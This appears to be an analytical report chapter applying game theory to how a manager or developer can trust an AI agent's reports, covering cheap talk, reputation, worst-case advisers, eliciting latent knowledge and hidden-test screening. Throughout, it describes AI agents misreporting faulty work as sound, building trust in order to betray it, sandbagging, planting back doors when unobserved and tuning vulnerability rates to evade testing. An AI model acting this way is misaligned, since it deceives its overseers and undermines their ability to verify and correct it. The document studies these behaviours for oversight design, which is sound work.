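The table gives the most informative equilibrium for several biases. The last column is the receiver's average squared loss, which would be 0 if she knew the state.

| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Boundaries between them | Receiver's average loss |
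|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.01, 0.18, 0.51 | 0.013 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.013, 0.347 | 0.026 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.035 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 |

When there are two intervals, the lower one has length (1 − 4b)/2, which shrinks to zero as b rises to 0.25. At 0.25 and above, only one interval remains, so every sender in effect says the same thing. Economists call this babbling. The two sides still agree that a better program deserves more staff, but the agent can no longer convey how good its program is.

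Babbling is also an equilibrium at every smaller bias, including zero. If the manager ignores reports, the agent has no reason to choose its words with care, and if its words have nothing to do with the program, she is right to ignore them. The formula for N(b) therefore gives an upper limit on what talk can convey. Crawford and Sobel showed that, under some further assumptions, both sides expect to do best in the equilibrium with the most intervals, but the model does not guarantee that they will reach it.

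The agent's bias also hurts the agent itself. With b = 0.12, its average loss is 0.098 under babbling and 0.050 in the two-interval equilibrium. If it always told the exact truth and the manager believed it, the loss would be only 0.014. The agent would gain by committing to honesty, but cheap talk gives it no way to do so.

### An agent that wants approval whatever the truth

The sender in this model exaggerates but still prefers a higher action for a better program, whereas a pure evaluation optimiser prefers approval just as strongly when the program is faulty.

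Suppose the manager can only accept or reject the program. Let p(m) be the probability that she accepts after reading report m. The agent's expected payoff from sending m is p(m), which does not depend on whether the program is sound. The agent therefore sends whichever report makes acceptance most likely, whether the program is sound or faulty, so the manager learns nothing from it.

This argument leaves one gap, when two reports win approval equally often. The agent then doesn't care which it sends, and it might happen to use one for sound programs and the other for faulty ones. But she accepts equally often after either report, so she isn't using the information. With or without such a tie, she decides as well as she would have with no report.

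Suppose that 60 of every 100 programs are sound, and that the manager gains 1 by accepting a sound program and loses 4 by accepting a faulty one. She then needs to be 80% confident that a program is sound before she accepts it. She remains 60% confident whatever the agent reports, so she rejects every program. Accepting them all would be worse, since she would gain 60 and lose 160. If she could tell which programs were sound, she would gain 60, and the agent would get 60 approvals instead of none.

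With a better agent, whose programs are sound 90% of the time, she would accept them all, including the ten faulty ones, and the report would still not affect her decision.

Honesty would help both sides here, so the agent would benefit if it could commit to a way of reporting. Economists call this case Bayesian persuasion. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (2023) explains that it differs from cheap talk in that the sender can credibly commit to a policy. The agent's best policy would be to report all 60 sound programs as sound, along with 15 of the 40 faulty ones. Exactly 80% of the 75 programs reported sound would then be sound, so the manager would be willing to accept them all. The agent would get 75 approvals. The manager would gain 60 from the sound programs and lose 60 on the faulty ones, leaving her no better off than if she had rejected everything.

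Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, find a similar limit in a larger problem. An AI sees a string of bits that a human has to guess, and it wants her to guess 1 as often as possible. When the AI commits to a policy that is best for itself, the human's expected score is at most one and a half times what she could achieve alone. If the bits are independent, she gains nothing.

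### Getting information out of an indifferent agent

An agent whose preferences don't depend on the true state has no inherent preference for lying. If the principal could reward an honest report as well as a dishonest one, the agent would have no reason to deceive her. *Adversarial Elicitation* (Iakovlev, 2026) shows how a principal can use this to extract information from such an agent.

The agent's principal chooses an action between 0 and 1, such as the share of staff to move to the new program, and the agent always wants it higher. Before the agent reports, she sets a rule that fixes her response to each possible report. With probability χ she has to follow the rule. Otherwise she does what she thinks best given the report. For example, an algorithm could apply the rule in a fraction χ of cases and a person could decide the rest.

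Suppose the program is either sound or faulty, and χ is one half. The rule moves everyone to the new program if the report is "sound" and nobody if it is "faulty". The agent's expected payoffs are:

- for reporting "sound": ½ × 1 + ½ × (the share she chooses after "sound" when free)
- for reporting "faulty": ½ × 0 + ½ × (the share she chooses after "faulty" when free)

If the agent sometimes sends each report, the two payoffs must be equal. The share she freely chooses after "faulty" must then exceed the share she chooses after "sound" by 1, so she must move everyone after "faulty" and nobody after "sound". If she moves everyone only when she is certain that the program is sound, and nobody only when she is certain that it is faulty, then the agent must say "faulty" when the program is sound and "sound" when it is faulty.

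The report is then fully informative but inverted. Since the meanings of words are only conventions here, the manager could reverse the rule and get truthful reports instead.

The mechanism depends on partial commitment. If the manager never commits to the rule, this is ordinary cheap talk, and the agent can send reports that convey nothing. If she always follows the rule, she can make the agent equally well off whichever of the two reports it sends, but then it loses nothing by answering at random. The agent has a reason to make its report informative only if a person interprets the report and acts on it.

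The drawback is that the manager does the wrong thing whenever the rule applies, which in the example is half of the time. She then moves everyone to a faulty program or keeps everyone off a sound one. The rule can be milder if it applies more often. If it applies with probability χ, the gap between its two responses needs to be only (1 − χ)/χ, which is one ninth when χ is 0.9. Iakovlev concludes that automation can come as close to complete as the principal likes, provided some chance of human judgement remains.

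The manager can, however, extract information from the agent without benefiting from it. Suppose that sound and faulty programs are equally common, that the manager's loss is the squared distance from the right share, and that the agent's payoff rises in proportion to the share. With the best rule for a given χ, her average loss is 1/(4χ). Ignoring the agent and moving half the staff would give her a loss of 0.25, so she never does better by eliciting the information.

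The receiver of a report can gain by responding with a gamble if gambles affect the two sides differently. In one of Iakovlev's examples, an auditor gives a bank a score between 0 and 1, and the bank dislikes risk, valuing a score at its square root. If 40% of banks have high standards, the auditor's best plan is to answer a report of "high" with a score of 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise, and a report of "low" with a score of one ninth every time. Both responses are worth one third to the bank, so it gains nothing by lying. If it reports truthfully, the auditor's payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.67.

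That plan assumes full commitment, so the bank could also babble. In another example, about an insurer and three types of applicant, Iakovlev calculates the payoff that partial commitment can guarantee the insurer. It is 0.23, compared with 0.21 without communication and 0.27 if the insurer could rely on the applicant to behave in the way that suits the insurer best. An AI that maximises its average reward would be risk-neutral in the reward itself, so a developer using this method would have to build risk aversion into the way the reward depends on the outcome.

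Iakovlev's guarantee assumes that the agent doesn't send the same message every time. He acknowledges that his mechanisms can't eliminate the equilibrium in which it does. He cites evidence that people tend to avoid such behaviour, but that is weak evidence about a trained model, which could learn to end every task with "complete and correct".

The balance is also delicate. If the rule in the example applied 51% of the time instead of 50%, the agent would do better to say "sound" whatever she did when free, and communication would collapse, whereas at 49% the report would lose only a little of its information. Accept-or-reject decisions add another difficulty, because a manager who accepts at 80% confidence fully approves a program that might be faulty. The agent can therefore mix some faulty programs in with the sound ones without losing anything.

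Other results on indifferent senders are fragile too. An agent reporting on two parts of a program might honestly say which is more reliable if it didn't care which one the developer trusted more. But *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* (2023) describes a 2021 result by Diehl and Kuzmics that informative talk disappears in models with several dimensions, like this one, once the receiver is unsure of the sender's exact preferences. For games with two states, *Robust equilibria in cheap-talk games with fairly transparent motives* (2023) finds that only some equilibria survive if the sender's preferences depend slightly on the state. Training is unlikely to leave an AI exactly indifferent, so a developer should prefer a scheme that tolerates small departures from indifference.

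### How well the theory fits a trained AI

The sender in a cheap talk model chooses its message after seeing the state. A trained AI also writes its report after doing the work, but training has already shaped how it tends to report, which looks a little like committing to a reporting policy in advance. Hasani Balyani and colleagues still prefer cheap talk as a model of AI advisers, because the advisers can't bind themselves to a policy that outsiders can verify.

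That seems right for the payroll manager, who sees one report and knows little about the policy behind it. A developer can learn more by running the model on thousands of tasks with known answers and measuring how often "complete and correct" is true. Her figures will apply to the manager's program only if the model reports in the same way when nobody knows the answer, which an evaluation optimiser may not do.

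Equilibrium analysis also assumes that the receiver knows what the agent wants and can't be fooled on average. *Friend or Foe* (2025) relaxes the first assumption by modelling an AI that may either share its designer's aims or oppose them. The second assumption is doubtful for human readers. According to *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), experiments have found that human senders reveal more than the theory predicts, and that receivers may give biased messages too much weight.

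Training doesn't require a wary reader either. If graders approve confident reports more often, training reinforces confident reports. A manager who believed them all would accept all 100 programs and end up 100 worse off than if she had rejected them. The agent can deceive her until she learns to distrust it, and only then does babbling result.

Developers also train models to be honest, which might act like a penalty for lying. In *Information Transmission with Cheap and Almost-Cheap Talk*, Kartik (2003) adds a penalty for misreporting to Crawford and Sobel's model and finds that, as that penalty becomes small, the outcome approaches that of pure cheap talk.

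The payroll example shows why a moderate loss from lying may not be enough. Suppose the agent gains 1 from approval and loses k whenever it calls a faulty program sound. If k is above 1, the agent never lies. If k is below 1, there is an equilibrium in which it calls 15 of the 40 faulty programs sound, and the manager accepts a fraction k of the programs it calls sound. She is exactly 80% confident in those programs, so her expected gains and losses from accepting them cancel, and she is willing to accept some and reject others. A lie gains the agent k on average and loses it k, so it is willing to lie sometimes. The reports now carry information, since "faulty" is always true, but the manager still gains nothing on average by accepting programs, so she is no better off than under babbling.

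The model also fits loosely because the principal partly designs the agent's payoff. Crawford and Sobel treat the bias as given, whereas a developer can try to reduce it by changing what training rewards. For example, she could stop giving higher scores to work that the agent describes as complete. That would remove a reason to lie, but to give the agent a reason to tell the truth, she would also have to reward accuracy, which requires finding out the truth in at least some cases.

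A report that someone may check is no longer cheap talk. Suppose the manager investigates a fraction q of the programs reported sound, and the agent loses L if she discovers a false claim. An agent with a faulty program expects to gain (1 − q) − qL from lying, so it has no incentive to lie if q is at least 1/(1 + L). If L is 9, she needs to investigate only one in ten of the programs reported sound, and she can accept all 60 sound programs. This works only for faults that an investigation would find. If nobody knows how to look for a privacy flaw, the agent's assurance about privacy is still cheap talk.

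Economists also study messages that the sender can withhold but not falsify. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces these models of "verifiable disclosure" to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981. In these models, a wary receiver assumes the worst about anything missing, which pushes the sender to disclose. The payroll manager could ask for a test record for each pay rule, from a system the agent can't alter, and treat any rule without a record as broken. Even an evaluation optimiser would then want to supply every favourable record it had, and she would know to investigate the rules with missing records.

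### When signs of effort become cheap

People often judge work by signs that are hard to fake. In signalling theory, which goes back to Michael Spence's work in 1973, a sign of quality is credible if it is harder for a poor worker to produce than for a good one. A freelance programmer who supplied thorough documentation and a point-by-point answer to the brief had spent hours on them, which a careless programmer usually wouldn't do.

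Hila (2026), in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, argues that AI undermines such signs. An AI can produce good work, but it can also produce defective work that looks convincing, and the person who delegated the task has to tell them apart. How much effort this takes depends on how well she understands the subject and AI. The payroll manager is in an especially weak position because she can't check code. The agent can attach twenty pages of neat documentation to the fake program as easily as to the sound one.

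Hila's paper contains no measurements, but evidence from online hiring supports its argument. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies coding jobs on Freelancer.com. Before language models became common, a closely tailored application predicted effort, and effort predicted success in the job. When choosing whom to hire, employers gave one standard deviation of extra tailoring the same weight as a bid $26 lower, where bids ranged from $30 to $250. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would complete the job.

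Galdin and Silbert then simulated the earlier market without informative applications. In the simulation, the top fifth of workers by ability were hired 19% less often and the bottom fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model, so they are less certain than the observed change in employers' behaviour.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same platform's introduction of an AI tool that writes cover letters. The correlation between tailoring a letter and getting a callback fell by 52%. It also fell for letters written without the tool, as we would expect if employers couldn't tell the two kinds apart. Employers therefore gave less credit to workers who still took trouble over their letters. The drop was larger among experienced employers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages.

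Other readers may be slower to adjust. *Blissful (A)Ignorance* (2025) reports that people still form overly positive impressions of others from their written messages, even though generative AI is widely used. In all these cases a person sent the message, whereas the payroll agent writes both the program and the evidence that it took care. That probably makes her problem worse, since the same process can produce both the fault and the polish that hides it.

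To turn cheap talk into verifiable disclosure, Hila recommends demanding evidence that is easy to verify, having other systems challenge the agent's output, and recording where its information came from. Hila also ranks cheap talk as the least trustworthy kind of communication, followed by verifiable disclosure and then Bayesian persuasion as the most trustworthy. Ranking Bayesian persuasion above verifiable disclosure is hard to justify. The manager gained nothing when the payroll agent committed to the reporting policy that suited it best, whereas a complete set of verified test records would have shown her which pay rules worked.

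As cover letters on Freelancer.com became less informative, employers relied more on reputation, and the correlation between callbacks and workers' reputation scores rose by 22%. Reputation can make talk credible when a sender expects to deal with the same people again and would suffer for lying. The manager could likewise check the payroll agent's record, but that record covers only the faults that someone noticed.

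## Theory: reading a report without knowing which agent wrote it

If the manager knows that her agent wants approval whether or not its work is sound, its reports are babbling, meaning that they carry no information, and she can ignore them. Usually she doesn't know whether she has a good agent or an evaluation optimiser. A claim that the program is sound is then some evidence that it is, if enough agents make that claim sincerely.

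Let g be the probability that the agent is good. Suppose, as before, that 60% of programs are sound, whichever kind of agent wrote them. Good agents report truthfully and evaluation optimisers always say "sound". Both kinds therefore call every sound program sound, and the optimisers also call their faulty programs sound. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a program reported sound really is sound is:

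0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4 × (1 − g)) = 0.6 / (1 − 0.4g)

The table applies this to 100 programs. The manager again gains 1 by accepting a sound program and loses 4 by accepting a faulty one.

| Share of good agents | Programs reported sound | Faulty programs among them | Chance that a reported program is sound | Her total if she accepts them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 40 | 60% | −100 |
| 50% | 80 | 20 | 75% | −20 |
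| 62.5% | 75 | 15 | 80% | 0 |
| 90% | 64 | 4 | 94% | 44 |
| 100% | 60 | 0 | 100% | 60 |

She accepts a program only if she is at least 80% confident in it, which requires at least 62.5% of agents to be good. When half are good, the report raises her confidence from 60% to 75%, so she still rejects the program, as she would have without a report.

The 62.5% figure is optimistic because it assumes that good agents notice every fault. If they notice only a fraction d of faults, g × d replaces g in the formula. If d is 75%, 83% of agents would have to be good, and if d is below 62.5%, the manager could not rely on the report even if every agent were good. The figure also assumes that both kinds of agent do equally sound work, which is generous because an evaluation optimiser neglects whatever the tests leave out. If only 40% of the optimisers' programs were sound, the manager would need 77% of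 agents to be good.

### What three statements are worth

The manager should decide how much to change her beliefs in response to a statement based on how much more likely she is to hear it when it is true than when it is false.

The statement "I share your goals" doesn't help a reader tell which agent wrote the report, because a good agent would say it truthfully and an evaluation optimiser would say it to win approval. If she was 50% confident that the agent was good before reading the statement, she is still 50% confident afterwards.

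The report "the work is sound" is weak evidence unless she already trusts the agent. She always hears it when the program is sound and hears it with probability 1 − g when the program is faulty, so it multiplies the odds that the program is sound by 1/(1 − g). That factor is 2 when half of agents are good and 10 when nine in ten are. The report also lowers her confidence that the agent is good from 50% to 37.5%, because good agents say it 60% of the time and optimisers say it every time.

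Only good agents report that the work is flawed here, so a reader who sees that report can be certain both that the program is faulty and that the agent is good. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) analyses a game with the same pattern in its last round. The adviser either shares the decision maker's preferences or always wants a higher action. In that round, the good adviser reports honestly and the biased one always recommends the higher action, so a recommendation against the higher action reveals a good adviser.

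### Admissions that earn trust

This makes an admission valuable to any agent that expects more work. Suppose 70% of agents are good, and the manager assigns a second job before she finds out whether the first program works. An evaluation optimiser values approval at 1 on the first job and 2 on the second.

If optimisers always said "sound", the manager would accept a first program reported sound, since it would have an 83% chance of being sound. But her confidence that the agent was good would drop to 58%, too low for her to accept a second program reported sound. An agent that admitted a fault would lose the first approval, but she would then be certain it was good, because only good agents would admit faults, and would accept its second program. The optimiser would get 1 for claiming success and 2 for admitting a fault, so it would not always say "sound".

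In one equilibrium, optimisers admit 40% of their faulty programs on the first job and none on the second. After a first report of "sound", the manager is exactly 62.5% confident that the agent is good, and accepts its second program half the time. The optimiser's expected payoff is then 2, whichever report it makes on the first job. After an admission, the manager is 85% confident that the agent is good, whereas before she would have been certain.

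In this equilibrium the admissions are still true, but only by convention, because an optimiser would do equally well by inventing faults in sound programs. If it called sound and faulty programs "flawed" at the same rate, about 9% of the programs it called flawed would be sound.

An agent may also be able to look candid without giving up approval. *Strategic argumentation* (Dziuda, 2011) studies an expert who holds arguments for and against an option. The expert can prove each argument it discloses, but not that it has disclosed them all. An honest expert discloses everything, and the arguments rarely all point the same way, so a one-sided report looks suspicious. In every equilibrium the biased expert therefore includes some unfavourable arguments. The payroll agent could likewise mention a badly named variable and a slow query while leaving out the privacy flaw.

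Reputation can distort good agents' reports too. In the first round of Morris's game, advising against the higher action always improves an adviser's reputation, and advising in favour always damages it, even if the advice turns out to be right, because good advisers sometimes misread the situation and so recommend the higher action less often than biased advisers do. A good adviser who wants people to listen in later rounds has a reason to advise against the higher action even when it is warranted. If the adviser cares enough about later rounds, no informative equilibrium exists. In the payroll case, a good agent might report doubts about a sound program to avoid sounding like an optimiser, and the manager would lose a program she could have used.

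The decision maker may still benefit overall. Concern for reputation makes biased advisers' reports less biased, and the first round helps to distinguish good advisers from bad ones. Morris shows that either of these benefits can be the largest effect, but so can the harm from good advisers' distorted reports. A developer can reduce that harm by rewarding only admissions that prove accurate. For example, she might ask for a separate confession and score it only for honesty.

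### Reputations built to be spent

Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985) models an extended relationship with someone whose motives are uncertain. An agent becomes credible by consistently supplying accurate and valuable information, so even an agent with bad motives has a reason to be reliable for a while. The theory describes when it is in such an agent's interest to "cash in on his reputation".

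*Reputation Pays* (Salonen and Wiberg, 1987) shows the mechanism in a five-round example. In each round a board appoints either a safe candidate, who is worth 0.5 to it, or a more able one, who is worth 1 if he serves the board and 0 if he serves himself. The board thinks there is a one-third chance that the able candidate is loyal. If he is disloyal, he gets 2 in a round for serving the board, 3 for serving himself, and at most 1 if the board passes him over.

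With only one round, the board would choose the safe candidate. With five, there is an equilibrium in which it appoints the able candidate for at least four:

- In rounds one to three, both types serve the board.
- In round four, the disloyal type serves himself half the time.
- In round five, the disloyal type always serves himself if appointed. The board appoints the able candidate half the time if he behaved well in round four, and never if he did not.

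In round four, the disloyal type expects a total of 4 whether he serves himself or behaves well. If he serves himself, he gets 3 and then 1 when the board drops him. If he behaves well, he gets 2 and then has an even chance of 3 or 1, which averages 2.

The board learns nothing from three rounds of perfect service because both types behave the same way, so its confidence in the candidate stays at one third. Good behaviour in round four raises that confidence only to one half. For the same reason, a payroll agent's spotless record on minor jobs might be weak evidence of what it would do on a job where one false report was worth more than its future reputation.

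The board nevertheless benefits from its uncertainty. It expects a total of 4.17 over the five rounds, compared with 2.5 from the safe candidate. If it knew the candidate's type from the start, it would expect only 3.33, because a disloyal candidate would have no reputation to protect. The manager might similarly get years of honest reports from an evaluation optimiser. However, Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), summarising such models, note that exploitation typically follows trust-building and destroys the trust.

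How well this fits an AI depends on its goals. An agent that cares only about reward on the current episode gains nothing from a reputation that would only help it later, so it would lie whenever lying raised its score. An agent that wants to stay in use has a reason to build trust, so the manager would see more honest reports from it, although its eventual betrayal might do her more harm.

### An adviser who may be hostile

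An evaluation optimiser wants approval, and this makes its reports predictable. Dworczak and Smolin (2026), in *Robust Trust*, ask how to use advice when nothing is known about what a misaligned adviser wants. With a known probability α the adviser is aligned and reports its honest belief. Otherwise it can send any message, and the decision maker plans for the message that would hurt her most. She chooses the rule for responding to advice that maximises:

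α × (her average payoff if the adviser is aligned) + (1 − α) × (her average payoff against the most damaging messages)

The paper's result for choices between two actions gives a simple threshold for the payroll decision. Correctly accepting sound programs gains 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 on average, and wrongly accepting faulty ones loses 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. The threshold is the larger number divided by the sum of the two, or 1.6/2.2, which is about 73%. Above it the manager should follow every report, and below it she should ignore them all.

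This exceeds the earlier threshold of 62.5% because a hostile agent also calls sound programs flawed. The manager then misses those programs, and truthful reports make up a smaller share of the "sound" reports she receives. A "flawed" report is also weaker evidence than before, since with α at 73%, a program reported flawed still has a 36% chance of being sound.

Trust can be partial when the manager has more than two options. Dworczak and Smolin prove that she can always do best by choosing a "trust region", a connected set of beliefs that she takes at face value. If the adviser reports a belief outside the region, she acts on whichever belief at its edge would serve her best if the report were true.

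Suppose that sound and faulty programs are equally common and that the agent reports the probability that its program is sound. An aligned agent's honest probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. The manager decides what share of staff to move, and her loss is the squared distance from the ideal share, which is 1 for a sound program and 0 for a faulty one. The trust region then extends on each side of one half by:

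½ × (1 − √(1 + α − 2α²)) / α

| Probability that the agent is aligned | Reports she takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 50% or less | none (she always acts on 50%) |
| 60% | 45% to 55% |
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the agent is 90% likely to be aligned and reports that its program is 99% likely to be sound, the manager should act as though the program were 76% likely to be sound. Aligned agents are seldom so certain, whereas a misaligned agent would use extreme claims to do as much damage as possible. The optimal rule amounts to ordinary Bayesian updating on the assumption that any misaligned agent is playing its most damaging strategy, so the manager doesn't need to commit to it in advance.

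In problems with two states of the world, an adviser is worth consulting only if α is above one half. With more states, the threshold can be as low as one divided by the number of states. Suppose exactly one of the payroll program's four modules is broken, each is equally likely to be the broken one, and the manager has time to inspect one. An agent that is 40% likely to be aligned names a module. She finds the fault 40% of the time by following the advice, even if a hostile agent would always name a working module, compared with 25% by guessing.

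Dworczak and Smolin suggest using such a rule in radiology, where a model estimates the probability that a tumour is malignant. Doctors would use intermediate estimates as reported, but treat a near-certain estimate as strong evidence that still needs support from follow-up tests or another reader.

Whether to discount extreme claims depends on what the unreliable adviser is like. Horner and Onuchic (2026), in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff*, consider a judge choosing between an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing, both of whom want to be chosen. They find an equilibrium in which the judge favours the more extreme claim and the expert is honest. In their model the quack isn't hostile, and the judge can compare each claim with some information of her own. The payroll manager, who has one agent and can't read code, is closer to the situation in *Robust Trust*.

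Planning for the worst case makes sense if a misaligned agent might be a schemer. If it only wants approval, the manager would be discarding useful advice. With α at 70%, she would ignore every report under the worst-case rule, although she would gain 12 per 100 by accepting the programs reported sound if the other 30% of agents were evaluation optimisers. She also has to know α, and she can't learn it from an agent's success on tests that aligned and misaligned agents alike would pass.

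### Two reporters that training cannot tell apart

It is difficult to avoid these problems by training the agent to report truthfully. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a technical report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, explains why with a hypothetical example. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner uses the predictions to choose actions whose results look good. Some actions would tamper with the cameras so that everything looked fine whatever was really happening. The model's internal calculations might represent the tampering even though nothing on screen reveals it. The problem, known as ELK, is how to train the model to report what it represents internally in such cases.

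The developer could add a "reporter" that reads the model's internal state and answers questions such as whether a diamond is still in its vault. She would train it on situations that people understand well enough to supply the answers. *Prizes for ELK proposals* contrasts two reporters that this training might produce. One uses "direct translation", putting what the model represents about the world into terms a person understands. The other is a "human simulator", which works out what a person would conclude from the observations and reports that.

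Both reporters give the same answers wherever people can judge the situation correctly, so both get perfect scores. They differ when someone has replaced the diamond and fooled the cameras. The direct translator says the diamond is gone, while the human simulator says it is safe. *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI*, a plain-language account of the problem, concludes that such training gives an AI no reason to prefer the truth over what the questioner believes.

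If both reporters fit every training example equally well, the examples don't change the odds between them, and adding more of the same sort doesn't help. The claim "I share your goals" is uninformative for the same reason.

Training examples that the reviewer judged wrongly favour the simulator, which predicts the reviewer's verdict. Suppose the payroll developer trains a reporter on 1,000 programs, and the reviewer judges 990 correctly but misses a fault in each of the other ten. A truthful reporter matches the reviewer's verdict 990 times. A simulator can match it all 1,000 times, so training pushes towards simulation. Neither reporter needs a motive or an intention to deceive.

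Better reviewing would catch more faults, and perhaps the developer could give the reviewer AI assistance or more time. But a capable simulator could learn to predict the better-informed reviewer instead. The two reporters would still disagree about any fault the improved review missed.

Another reply is that a simulator has to predict what the reviewer will notice. Suppose a program is faulty and the reporter scores a point for matching the reviewer's verdict. If it estimates a 30% chance that the reviewer will miss the fault, its expected score is 0.7 for saying "flawed" and 0.3 for saying "sound". The truthful answer has the higher expected score as long as the estimated chance of a miss is below one half. A developer can make misses harder to predict by varying the reviewers and keeping their methods private. This protection is weakest for faults that nobody knows how to find, because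 the reporter can predict with confidence that every reviewer will miss them.

Others doubt that the two reporters are equally favoured when this training begins. A language model has already learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including honest ones, and later training might strengthen an honest pattern that then carries over to cases nobody can check. Random errors in the reviewer's verdicts might not prevent this, but systematic errors are more worrying because they repeatedly reward simulation. Early training also gives a model far more practice at predicting what people would write than at describing its own internal state, which could favour the simulator instead.

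ARC ran a contest for solutions, and its *ELK prize results* describe a strategy that uses pairs of situations in which the cameras show the same thing but the diamond is safe in only one. A human simulator must give the same answers in both, so the developer could reward reporters whose answers respond to what is really happening. But responsiveness alone doesn't guarantee truth, because a reporter whose answers varied with some irrelevant hidden detail would also earn the reward.

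ARC's later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* sets the narrower goal of distinguishing cases where the model predicts that the diamond will really stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that the diamond will only appear to stay there. A method that did this could warn the manager about a suspicious program without explaining what was wrong with it.

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* also provides experimental evidence that models can represent a correct answer while giving a wrong one. Researchers trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, then looked for the correct answer using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. The probes usually found it, especially in the middle layers, whatever answer the model had given.

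This is encouraging for the payroll manager, because a probe might detect that an agent has represented a fault that its report omits. But the researchers had planted the errors themselves, so they could check each probe against the right answers. ARC posed ELK as a worst-case problem, in which the model has information that no person could label. A probe trained only on faults that a reviewer can recognise might still learn to predict what the reviewer would believe, and it would then miss the same faults as the reviewer.

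## Theory: what hidden tests can and cannot reveal

The manager can rely on a report only if she has some reason to think that a good agent wrote it, and tests that both kinds of agent would pass give her no such reason. A hidden test, which the agent can't tell apart from real use, might give her one, because an agent that behaves well only when tested has to choose how to behave without knowing whether it is being tested.

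A test that the agent recognises doesn't help the manager judge whether to trust it. Suppose an agent wants to plant a back door (a concealed way in) in the company's real payroll system, but gains nothing by planting one in a trial system. If it can tell the two apart, it writes clean code in the trial and plants the back door in the real system. A good agent also writes clean code in the trial, so the result shouldn't change the manager's opinion of her agent. A pass does prove that the agent can write clean code, as Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, but a failure doesn't prove that it can't, because an agent can underperform on purpose.

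Current models sometimes recognise when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that this awareness has already affected the results of alignment evaluations, and *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations* argues that such results are not valid unless evaluators correct for it.

### The hidden-test game

Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, work out what a principal can learn when the agent doesn't recognise the tests. Their game runs as follows:

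1. The agent is either aligned or misaligned, and only the agent knows which.
2. It takes N tests. In each one it chooses between a good action, which the principal wants, and a bad action.
3. It remembers nothing from one test to the next.
4. The principal looks at the results and decides whether to deploy the agent.
5. If she does, the agent faces the same choice once more, with real consequences.

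A developer can keep the agent from remembering earlier tests by running fresh copies of it or resetting it after each test. The agent may know all the rules, but it can't know whether it is in the first test, the last test or the real task. So it can only pick a probability p of taking the good action and use it every time.

An aligned agent always takes the good action. A misaligned agent gets 0 if the principal doesn't deploy it. In deployment it gains R from the bad action and loses 1 from the good one. If the principal deploys only agents that pass every test, the misaligned agent's expected payoff is:

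p^N × [(1 − p)R − p]

The first factor is its chance of passing every test, and the bracket is what it expects from deployment. A higher p makes deployment more likely but less worthwhile. The best compromise is:

p = NR / [(N + 1)(R + 1)]

When R is 1, this becomes N / [2(N + 1)]. With three tests, the agent takes the good action three times in eight, so it passes all three with probability (3/8)³, or about 5%.

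The table starts from 100 agents, half of them misaligned with R = 1. As before, the manager gains 1 from good work and loses 4 from bad work.

| Hidden tests | Chance that a misaligned agent takes the good action each time | Chance that it passes every test | Chance that an agent with a perfect record is misaligned | Manager's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 20% | 16 |
| 2 | 33% | 11% | 10% | 37 |
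| 3 | 38% | 5% | 5% | 44 |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 1.2% | 49 |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 0.04% | 50 |

Without tests, she would get 0 by rejecting every agent and lose 150 by deploying them all. Most of the improvement comes from catching misaligned agents before deployment, which Chen and colleagues call screening. The tests also have a disciplining effect, because a misaligned agent that passes three tests doesn't know that it has reached the real system, so it still writes clean code there three times in eight.

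### What commitment adds

The manager doesn't need to commit in advance to deploying only agents with perfect records, because she would follow that rule anyway. A single bad action proves that an agent is misaligned, and she is confident enough to deploy an agent once it has passed a few tests with no failures.

Commitment matters if the misaligned agent is so keen on deployment that it would behave well most of the time to get it. If R is 9, the agent would accept deployment even if it had to take the good action up to 90% of the time. The manager breaks even at 80%, so she could profit from an agent she knew to be misaligned. If she commits to running many tests and deploying any agent that takes the good action in slightly under 90% of them, a misaligned agent will take it about that often. Her total approaches 75 per 100 agents, compared with 50 if she could identify and reject every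 misaligned agent.

She can't get this result without commitment. If a misaligned agent behaved well 90% of the time, she would want to deploy it whatever the test results, and it would then have no reason to behave well. With eight tests, there is an equilibrium in which it behaves well exactly 80% of the time. There, she gains nothing from deploying it, and her total is 50.

Commitment can also substitute for the agent's loss of memory. An agent that remembers every earlier task may still be unsure whether the current one is real if the manager draws the number of tests at random. Suppose she draws from 0 to 9. The agent with R = 1 does best to take the bad action immediately, which nine times in ten happens in a test. But if she draws 0, she has to deploy an untested agent, at an average loss of 1.5, so she would rather break her rule. Chen and colleagues prove that if she can't commit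 to a rule, tests of an agent with a full memory have no value to her.

### Milder aims

The misaligned agent in this game is a worst case, because it would rather go unused than do the job properly. Kovařík and colleagues also consider a milder agent that is indifferent between the two. For example, a company might run a coding assistant on 1,000 hidden tests and then use it 10,000 times.

If the assistant wrote vulnerable code at a fixed rate of 1%, it would have less than one chance in 20,000 of passing every test. A strategic assistant would instead choose a rate of about 0.1%. It would have a 37% chance of passing every test and would go on to introduce about ten vulnerabilities. Running more tests would reduce the number of vulnerabilities but hardly change its chance of passing, because the assistant would lower its rate to match.

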